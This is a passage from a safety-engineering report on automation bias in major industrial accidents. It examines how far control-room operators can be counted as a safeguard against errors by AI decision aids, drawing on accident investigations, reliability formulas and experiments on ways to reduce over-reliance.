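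The operator over-relied to some extent on a faulty instrument, but staff had reported the fault before the start-up, and supervisors had decided there was no time to fix it. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020), in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, add that the instrument was not calibrated for the density of the liquid in the tower. A supervisor also signed off the alarm checks as complete when technicians had done only some of them. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, usually sleeping five or six hours a night, and the CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed.

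### Royal Majesty: a position that was only an estimate

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had much better equipment and less warning that it might fail. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but does not correct for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates.

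The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the ship ran aground at night near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but always from the satellite receiver. A second system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and was working correctly. The officer on the last watch said he did not use Loran-C to check the satellite position. The chief officer, who had the previous watch, testified that he compared the two systems at 5 pm and 6 pm and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the captain found after the grounding.

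Two alarms might have helped but did not. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew had left the depth alarm at zero instead of resetting it to three metres. According to the NTSB, the autopilot's off-track alarm had a limit of 200 metres, but the position it received showed the ship on course.

The chief officer's main mistake, taking a radar target for the first buoy of the shipping lane, was understandable. The target appeared at the time, direction and distance he expected, and glare from the setting sun stopped him from confirming it by eye. The officer who took over from him is harder to excuse. He did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the satellite position showed the ship on track. He also took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. The captain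 treated both buoy reports as confirmation of the ship's position, although the second was based on the faulty satellite position.

Of the four accidents, this is the clearest case of over-reliance. The investigators ruled out fatigue, the weather was clear, and an officer could have compared the two positioning systems in moments. The NTSB named over-reliance in its probable cause, but also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. A loud alarm would have been harder to miss than the receiver's one-second chirp. The receiver had a connection for one, but nobody had used it.

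### Marshall: true alarms explained away

In the Marshall, Michigan, oil spill, pipeline staff instead disbelieved correct alarms. An oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst there at 5.58 pm on 25 July 2010, as the control centre in Edmonton was finishing a planned shutdown. Michigan Public (2012), a radio station, reports that operators blamed the alarms on "column separation", a bubble in the line that they thought they could clear by pumping harder.

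The operators restarted the pipeline twice after it ruptured. NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012) puts the total spill at 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres), with the restarts accounting for 81 per cent. The rupture went undiscovered for more than 17 hours. According to the trade magazine ISHN, a local utility worker then found the oil and called the company.

A bubble may have been a reasonable first guess. But oil eventually fills a bubble and never fills a broken pipe, so each failed restart was evidence of a break. As an invented example, suppose that 99 in 100 such alarms come from bubbles, and that a restart clears nine bubbles in ten but never fixes a break. If a bubble that survives one restart is no harder to clear with the next, the chance of a break rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent after one failed restart and 50 per cent after two. An explanation that was sensible at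 first can therefore become dangerous if nobody reconsiders it.

The main human failure was therefore distrust of the alarms, or too much trust in a familiar explanation for them. Telling the staff to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped and could have made them more likely to dismiss the alarms. Maintenance also mattered, because the pipe burst where small cracks had grown and joined. ISHN reports that the NTSB blamed pervasive organisational failures at Enbridge and weak federal regulation.

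### Why hindsight makes the label too easy

NTSB chair Debbie Hersman compared Enbridge's staff to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films (Michigan Public, *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill*, 2012). The comparison is easy to make once everyone knows that the pipe had burst, but it does not explain why three shifts failed to recognise the break. If the cause had been a bubble, the same restarts might have looked competent.

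With hindsight, an investigator can describe the same behaviour as too much trust in an instrument or too little. At Texas City, for example, one instrument supplied both the level reading and a high-level alarm, which had been on since 3.09 am. The crew believed the reading and carried on despite the alarm.

A fairer test is to ask what people knew at the time and how often the same behaviour had ended safely. The CSB could partly answer the second question from computer records of earlier start-ups, which showed that operators normally overfilled the tower. Retraining or replacing one crew would therefore have left the practice in place. For Marshall, the equivalent would be a count of how often staff had blamed alarms on a bubble and been right.

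The NTSB applied this kind of test to one of the missed warnings on the Royal Majesty. Nearly two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a call to a cruise ship at a position close to the Royal Majesty's true position. The investigators thought it reasonable that the officer on watch did not respond, because the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was, the call did not sound urgent, and much of the conversation was in Portuguese.

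BP was quicker to blame individuals. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that the company announced disciplinary action against supervisors and workers and fired several employees. BP's investigators had not yet established whether the tower's back-up alarms had worked when they wrote their interim report, although they assumed the alarms had not. CSB's report cites the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity, which is true but does not help prevent them.

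### A comparison of 60 accident reports

Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, tried to measure how common over-reliance is in accidents. They compared 30 CSB reports on process plants with 30 NTSB reports on vehicles that drive themselves at least partly, and gave each accident a main type of failure:

| Type of failure | Process plants | Automated vehicles |
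|---|---|---|
| Human error in a procedure or operation | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Over-reliance on automation | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Passive monitoring | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Confusion about the automation's mode | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Missed or late maintenance or inspection | 23.3% | 3.3% |

By this count, over-reliance was the main failure in six of the plant accidents and nine of the vehicle accidents. None of the plant accidents involved AI, so the researchers use them only to anticipate problems that AI might cause.

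The percentages are a rough guide at best. A version of ChatGPT extracted the information from the reports, and one researcher then checked and coded it. The two co-authors reviewed the work, but nobody coded the reports independently. The paper also describes the plant accident reports both as the 30 most recent and as a stratified random sample. Even with a random sample and perfect coding, six cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true share between about 8 and 39 per cent.

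The categories add up to 100 per cent, so each accident has only one label, which leaves out much of what happened. Texas City, for example, could fit at least four of the five categories. Wen and colleagues also define over-reliance as a delay due to trust in automation, whether or not the trust was reasonable.

The study also found that human intervention fully succeeded in only two of the 30 plant accidents and four of the 30 vehicle accidents. These counts are weak evidence of how well people work as a safeguard, because CSB usually has nothing to investigate when an operator stops an accident completely.

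### What is known about AI in industrial accidents

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of the Norwegian regulator Havtil, wrote that nobody had yet investigated an AI incident in the petroleum industry, in Norway or internationally. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz said that the regulator had received no reports of AI incidents and had seen no systematic reporting within companies. Havtil also had no criteria for what companies should report.

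This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Most of them advise a person who makes the final decision, so an accident report may record only that an operator opened the wrong valve. Unless investigators ask what was on the operator's screen, they may never learn that an AI tool recommended it. Lootz and colleagues also found that suppliers do not always tell customers when they change a tool. After an accident, a company may therefore be unable to establish which version its staff were using or reproduce the advice they received.

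A clean record sets only a loose upper limit on the incident rate, as with 500 error-free uses of a tool, and under-reporting loosens it further. If 50 plants have each used an AI tool for two years without a reported incident, the rate could still be as high as about three per 100 plant-years (at 95 per cent confidence), even if every incident would be reported. If people recognise and report only one incident in ten, the rate could be as high as about 30 per 100 plant-years, or about one every three years at each plant.

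Without these reports, the industry also loses a way to improve. Havtil has tracked precursors of major accidents, such as gas and oil leaks and well-control incidents, since 1999. Lootz and colleagues argue that learning from such events has helped make Norwegian operations safer. The equivalent for AI would include wrong advice that someone caught in time. Companies would have to record this advice even when nothing else went wrong, although staff have the least reason to report it then.

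Supervisors at Buncefield could free the gauge themselves in a few moments when it stuck, so they had little reason to log the fault. The depot's defects log did not show that the gauge had stuck 14 times, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed.

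## The operator as a safeguard against AI error

Companies often argue that an AI tool is safe because a person will step in when it goes wrong. Nobody can check this claim directly without records of wrong advice that someone caught in time. But safety engineers can test the assumptions behind it, because they have rules for deciding when a person counts as a safety barrier.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the success of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Relying on a control-room operator as a safeguard against AI error assumes that the operator will notice the error, have information that does not come from the tool, have the time and skill to respond, and have the authority and willingness to overrule the tool.

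All five premises must hold at once. If each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the operator would stop only about 59 per cent of the tool's errors. For the operator to stop 90 per cent of them, each premise would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

### What Norwegian audits found

The Norwegian regulator Havtil has heard many times in audits and meetings with the oil and gas industry since 2018 that the operator is a safeguard against AI error. Lootz and colleagues report that developers, managers and sales staff expect people to be good at monitoring AI and intervening if it fails. Yet research on the limits of such monitoring "seems to be unknown" to some of them.

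Some developers replied that future users take part in their projects. Lootz and colleagues found that these users sometimes joined late, or thought mainly about normal operation and gave little thought to how the system would perform in an accident. Projects often left out the workers' safety delegates and seldom involved human factors specialists. Companies also tended to assess one person working with one tool, although a control room contains several people and many systems.

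In 2025, many models were only 70 to 90 per cent accurate in tests, according to Lootz and colleagues. At those rates, a person would have to correct one to three outputs in ten, so correcting errors would be a routine part of the job rather than a backup for rare failures. Newer tools may need far fewer corrections.

These are a regulator's observations, with no count of companies or projects, so they do not show how common each weakness is. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew a lot about major accidents. Still, Havtil describes reliance on constant human monitoring as a general finding. In May 2025 it reminded the industry that existing rules on managing barriers also apply to AI.

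### Testing the five premises

Trained people can be good at noticing errors. The pilots in Casner's study nearly always noticed that an instrument had failed, and more automation did not lower the measured awareness of the nuclear crews at Halden. But a tool that silently misses a danger gives the operator no reason to look. HSE's fuel storage standards give no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks, so a company cannot simply expect its operators to check the tool from time to time.

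The French industrial risk institute INERIS has a similar rule in its *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009). A human barrier starts at level 2, which means it cuts the risk by a factor of 100. Assessors then deduct levels for weaknesses in detection, diagnosis and action. If the operator's planned workload does not include the check, the barrier loses both levels and counts for no risk reduction.

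Scheduling the check may not be enough if the work is dull. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a formula for how often an operator will fail to respond correctly. With one practice a year and every other condition normal, the failure rate is about 2.2 per cent. Boring work that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies this by five, to 11 per cent, just over the 10 per cent limit for counting the operator as a protection layer.

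Operators often know things that the tool does not. A colleague in the field may smell petrol, or the ship's crew may call to say they have increased the pumping rate. The plant's raw readings can also expose a bad forecast, but only if the fault lies in the model. If the forecast is wrong because the level gauge has stuck, checking that gauge will seem to confirm the forecast.

Operators have a better chance of handling an upset that develops slowly. Bridges and colleagues cite 1983 estimates that a nuclear control-room worker has a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with 10 minutes to think, and a 99 per cent chance with 40. But that time starts only once the operator knows that something is wrong.

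Suppose a tank will overflow 40 minutes after the level passes its safe limit. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish responding within half that time, or 20 minutes. If the operator needs 10 minutes to decide what to do and 5 to close the valve, an alarm at the limit leaves enough time. If the operator relies on the AI tool for a warning that never comes and finds the problem only at a check made every 15 minutes, the response could take 30 minutes, which is too long for the operator to qualify as a protection layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some decisions leave no time for a person to intervene.

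The best evidence that operators have the skill to act as a safeguard comes from 98 drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, at plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Every operator took the right action in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. With no failures in 98 drills, the true failure rate is probably below about 3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that analysts usually assume.

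However, the testers handed each operator a card that named the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge. The drills did not require anyone to disagree with a tool either. Bridges and colleagues also rule out any credit for diagnosing a novel fault. This exclusion matters for AI because conditions missing from a tool's training data will often be new to the operator too. Loss of practice could make such faults even harder to diagnose.

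**Authority and willingness to intervene.** A company can give operators written authority to overrule the tool or stop the unit without asking anyone. Making them willing to use that authority is harder, because an operator who disagrees with a good tool will usually be wrong.

Suppose an operator suspects trouble once a month when the plant is fine and the tool correctly gives no warning. Over ten years, that makes 120 false suspicions. If one dangerous state arises in that time and the tool misses one in 100 such states, the expected number of missed dangers is 0.01. Even an operator who spotted every danger the tool missed would be right in only about one in 12,000 disagreements with it.

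An operator who always deferred to the tool would therefore look sensible for an entire career. If an accident would cost $1 billion, acting on each suspicion is worth about $83,000 on average. That easily justifies sending someone to read a gauge or pausing a tank transfer, but not, on cost alone, a shutdown that loses $1 million. Operators are more likely to use their authority if they have a cheap and safe way to do so.

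### When both miss the same danger

An operator who is reliable on average may still fail in the few cases where the tool fails. Suppose an AI tool misses 1 in 100 dangerous states, and an operator working without it misses 1 in 10. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same state 1 time in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). If a dangerous state occurs once every ten years and there is no other barrier, this means an average of one accident every 10,000 years.

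If the operator misses 70 per cent of the dangerous states that the tool misses, both fail in 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 of cases, or 7 in 1,000, which gives 0.0007 accidents a year. A company that assumed the two fail independently would underestimate its accident rate by a factor of seven.

An operator can miss 70 per cent of the dangerous states that the tool misses without being careless. Of ten such states, for example, four might involve a faulty sensor that the operator also depends on, and six a flaw in the model. The operator might miss all four states involving the sensor and, reassured by the lack of a warning, three of the other six. A separate sensor would help with the sensor faults but not with the false reassurance.

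Researchers could measure the effect of a tool's reassurance by showing the cases it missed to operators who work without it, much as Skitka did with students in 1999.

The tool and operator together are still much safer than the operator alone, who would allow 0.01 accidents a year. But most of the improvement comes from the tool. If someone acted on every warning but nobody looked for dangers the tool had missed, there would be 0.001 accidents a year. The operator's vigilance lowers that figure by 30 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent the company assumed.

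This mistake can make a plant more dangerous if it leads the company to remove another barrier. Suppose a plant has an operator and an independent barrier that cuts the risk by a factor of 100, and its accident rate is 0.0001 a year. If the company replaces the barrier with the tool, it will calculate the same rate as before, but the real rate will rise to 0.0007 a year.

Independence is more plausible if the operator and the tool examine the plant separately and then compare results. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* favours this parallel arrangement, in which AI audits a person's work as it happens rather than replacing a step in it. The company would still have to show that the two do not rely on the same faulty data.

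### How safety analysts treat dependence

Layer-of-protection analysis, the method behind HSE's criteria for protection layers, treats each layer as either fully independent or not independent at all. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each layer that counts as independent, and gives the others no credit. In the example, the operator reduces the risk left by the tool by a factor of only 1.4, so giving the operator no credit is much more accurate than giving the usual factor of 10.

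INERIS applies a similar rule to human barriers. If two barriers with the same function share an operator or a valve, the analyst counts only the weaker one. An extra check before a hazardous activity can add one level of credit where there is no time pressure, but INERIS does not add the checks' full scores together. One reason is that people who trust each other may make informal arrangements and stop checking properly. An engineer who trusts an AI reviewer could also stop checking properly.

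Analysts do not always follow these rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE after the Buncefield explosion. Many failed to show that their layers of protection were independent. One treated a failed tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and then counted alarms from the same gauge as protection. Many also assumed that operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten, a figure they took from an international standard without evidence from their own site.

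The sample was small, and the reviewers worked only from the companies' documents. But if specialists could overlook a shared gauge, which appears on the plant's drawings, they could easily overlook a shared AI tool, which may not appear there.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at particular tasks, allows for partial dependence. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a widely used method from 1983, has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives its formulas, in which *k* is the chance of failing at a task when earlier failures have no influence. The table applies them to the example, with *k* = 0.1.

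| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the operator misses what the tool missed | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.00015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 23% | 0.00023 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 0.00055 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.001 |

The 70 per cent in the example lies between high and complete dependence. Yang and Park also combine the five formulas into one:

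chance of failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. It is 0.05 at the low level, about 0.14 at the moderate level and 0.5 at the high level. Skitka's results for unannounced events (*k* = 0.03 without the aid and a 41 per cent chance of failure with it) give an *a* of about 0.39, between moderate and high.

The formulas have little empirical support. THERP's developers chose the levels without a documented technical basis and recommended that others revise them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of actions by student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1, and each was based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The formulas also describe successive human actions, so they apply to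 a person who relies on an AI tool only by analogy.

A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems better suited to AI. Analysts work out how one human failure changes the conditions for the next task, then recalculate the chance of failure under those conditions. They could ask how an AI tool's wrong diagnosis changes the operator's expectations, the readings on the screen and the time left. They would still need experiments to measure these effects.

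### Equinor's framework

The Norwegian energy company Equinor has proposed a way to account for AI in its existing assessments of major accident risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three Equinor employees, criticises other approaches for relying too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. The proposed method starts with the barriers on a particular installation and examines how the AI affects each one.

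Equinor distinguishes technical barrier elements, such as a shutdown valve, from operational ones, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. An AI application can have three roles:

- It can be a technical barrier element itself, for example by shutting down equipment.
- It can affect how well a technical element works, for example by monitoring the condition of a shutdown valve.
- It can affect how well people perform a safety-critical task, for example by diagnosing a fault during an alarm flood.

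The company then looks for three kinds of weakness. Technical weaknesses include a model that becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Interaction weaknesses include operators relying too much on a tool, or rejecting a useful one because they distrust it. Organisational weaknesses include unclear responsibilities, loss of skill and too little money to maintain the model.

This framework helps prevent double counting. Under it, a diagnosis aid for the propane leak would be an influence on the operator's task, not a separate barrier. The company would therefore assess one barrier, with a failure rate that the aid could raise or lower.

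Bridges and colleagues multiply the operator's failure rate by 0.2 when the diagnosis is obvious and by 20 when a display is misleading. These factors allow a rough estimate of how an AI aid changes the failure rate. If correct advice makes the diagnosis obvious and wrong advice acts like a misleading display, an operator with a basic failure rate of 2.2 per cent will fail in 0.44 per cent of cases when the aid is right and 44 per cent when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.9 per cent, but half of the remaining failures occur in the one case in 100 where the aid is wrong.

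Bridges and colleagues did not develop these factors for AI, so the numbers only illustrate the method. Ringstad and colleagues give no numbers or worked example, and they acknowledge that companies still need practical tools to apply the framework. They also point out that some AI models change as they learn, so a single assessment may not stay valid.

### Automatic shutdown as an alternative

An independent automatic shutdown avoids many of the problems of relying on an operator. On a petrol tank, it would stop the flow at a critical level regardless of the AI tool's output or the operator's judgement. If the shutdown failed one time in ten, independently of the tool, the two together would allow 0.0001 accidents a year, the figure the company wrongly claimed for the tool and the operator.

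A good shutdown system can be more reliable than an operator. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator typically fails to act correctly in one in ten cases, or at best one in 100 if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Engineers can build automatic systems that fail less than once in 100 demands, though they have to prove this for the whole chain from sensor to valve. In the review by Chambers and colleagues, 11 of the 15 studies recommended adding a safety-rated system or replacing the existing alarm with one, usually one that closes the inlet valve automatically.

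Automatic systems can also have hidden weaknesses in common with other barriers. HSE warns about shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures. Even an independent barrier can fail, as the disabled switch at Buncefield showed.

The reliability of a simple shutdown system depends heavily on how often technicians test it. If a switch fails dangerously once in 20 years on average and technicians test it every year, it will be out of action about 2.5 per cent of the time. If they test it every four years, this rises to about 10 per cent. DNV has warned about using data analysis to justify less frequent tests, and these figures give an idea of the risk.

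One clear advantage of operators is that they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. This matters where stopping is itself dangerous. Chambers and colleagues note, for example, that automatically closing the inlet valve while a ship is unloading may need careful thought.

A shutdown system also needs a measurable limit that someone has set in advance. It can stop the flow into a tank when the level reaches 12 metres, but it cannot recognise that several readings, each normal on its own, together indicate danger. The operator has to deal with the dangers that nobody foresaw, including the novel faults for which Bridges and colleagues give no credit to a human response.

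## Measures against over-reliance

Companies that still need people to catch an AI tool's mistakes can try to help them catch more. In terms of the checking rule, a measure can give users a more accurate idea of how often the tool errs (p), make a check more likely to find the error (d) or make checking take less time or effort (c). A measure that helps users catch wrong advice may still not help them notice a problem the tool fails to flag.

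### Warnings and failure training

The cheapest measure is to warn users that the tool can be wrong. This should help people who think the tool is infallible, but the students in Skitka's 1999 experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Teaching users about automation bias works a little better. Skitka and her colleagues taught some of the 144 students in their follow-up experiment about it, and those students made fewer commission errors but not fewer omission errors. A trained user can question a wrong instruction, but has nothing to question when the aid gives no instruction.

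People trained to use AI remain at risk of relying on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, compared the effects of wrong and error-free advice from a language model. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, reports that confident but wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. All the doctors in the trial had been trained, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

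A general warning is easy to write, but it applies equally to every output, so a user who takes it seriously may neglect a good tool. A specific warning, such as "This aid has no data from start-ups", is more useful because the operator can see from it when to check.

Training in which the tool actually fails exposes users to errors they might otherwise not see for years. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students became warier only of the kind of failure they had experienced, so training should include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

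Stein describes a case in which training neglected independent checks. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified them as threats. Three people died. A later analysis found that the crews' training had put too little emphasis on verifying the system's classifications.

Failure training takes simulator time, and it can make trainees overestimate the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 uses but fails twice in a 20-case training session, trainees may conclude that it is wrong one time in ten. Instructors can tell them the true rate. How often to repeat the training is less clear, because the laboratory experiments followed its effects for hours, and in a plant they would have to last for months.

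### Explanations

An explanation should help users spot wrong advice by showing what the tool based it on. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Each saw two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

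Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Explanations may still have a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss.

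According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To detect the bias, clinicians had to notice this and realise that it undermined the diagnosis.

In another medical experiment, explanations added little to correct predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant.

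Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the propane example, if the aid's explanation is that a partly shut valve would account for the falling pressure, the operator has to redo the diagnosis to test it. If the explanation is instead that a partly shut valve should bring the vessel meter below 50 tonnes an hour, the operator only has to look at the meter, which reads 54.

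Explanations of AI advice take time to read, and a bad one can make wrong advice more convincing. Romeo and Conti warn that explanations may reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced staff. They consider getting users to verify the advice themselves more promising.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Displays that show what the automation is doing and why address loss of situation awareness. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on such displays with licensed crews of plant operators in full-scope nuclear simulators.

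In two of the experiments, screens showed what the automation for individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation controls or protects the equipment, and includes controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The results appeared to confirm that such displays improve crews' performance. In the other experiment, software carried out whole procedures and showed its actions on its own display, but the benefit did not reappear.

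An AI aid that diagnoses faults and proposes steps is more like the procedure software than a controller on one valve, so the encouraging results may not apply to it.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a later report for the US Department of Energy, reviewed tests of the best-known design model for such displays. The tests used military decision aids. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and the few gains in situation awareness were small. Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to accept the model, partly because its displays differed so much between experiments.

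They also describe the danger of hiding automation altogether. Boeing designed MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, to work without pilots noticing it. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

More information can also lead people to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people verified a decision aid's advice less often when the aid was more transparent, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers counted the reduced checking as a benefit, since people also decided faster. For a safeguard, the result is mixed, because people who check less have fewer chances to find a rare error. Transparency displays also take up screen space and attention, which are scarce during an alarm flood.

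### Confidence figures

A confidence figure should show users which outputs to check. It is meant to reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which occurs when people follow a tool on the wrong occasions. If a tool is right in 99 per cent of the cases it marks "99% sure" and in 60 per cent of those it marks "60% sure", an operator with time to check only one output knows to choose one marked "60% sure".

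The best recent test combined this idea with a second opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

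The case ratings averaged the outputs of three language models from different families. This could work well for errors peculiar to one model, but if all three lacked information about small propane leaks, a wrong diagnosis could still be rated green. The trial also cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the case rating helped more.

A light that marks suspicious outputs can cause engineers to miss more errors if it fails to mark enough of them. Suppose an engineer finds half of a tool's errors when checking every output, but nine in ten of the errors among marked outputs when checking only those. The engineer then finds more errors with the light only if it marks more than about 56 per cent of them (0.5 / 0.9). Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still difficult to calculate reliable confidence figures for language models.

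### Requiring a person's own judgement first

Some tools use interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to make users think before accepting advice. They mainly target commission errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

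Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. With forcing, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
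| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, with no measurable loss overall. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait.

In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), Buçinca recalls that participants disliked the interruptions, but their ratings suggest the dislike was mild. On a five-point scale, they rated forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but their trust and their willingness to use the system often were not significantly lower. However, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose an interface by staff preference could therefore choose the less safe one.

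Other tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to document review. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth had no prompts.

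People prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people given "what if" prompts, but not significantly fewer than people given no prompts. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. The paper's evidence is therefore too weak to support its conclusion that this prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants found the "what if" prompts more helpful, although the group given them accepted the most faulty drafts.

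Doctors did not clearly benefit from giving their opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a custom version of GPT-4 with 70 US doctors. Average scores were 85 per cent when the AI's opinion came first, 82 per cent when the doctor's came first and 75 per cent with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the AI-first group did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

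The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence of how well each arrangement would catch one. It did reveal a problem with independence. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A company that wants two separate opinions therefore also has to hide the person's answer from the AI.

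### Accountability and a second reviewer

Holding people personally accountable is meant to stop them from leaving responsibility to the tool or to a colleague. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in their simulated flight tasks showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what people are accountable for, because an engineer who answers only for finishing a review on time has little extra reason to check the AI's draft.

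Accountability takes few resources to introduce, but it can turn into blame. Staff who expect to be punished for relying on wrong advice from an AI tool may hide errors they caught late, and the company then loses the records it needs to estimate how often the tool fails.

A second reviewer should catch what the first misses, but needs time to do so. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs did no better than individuals when the second person also had arithmetic to do.

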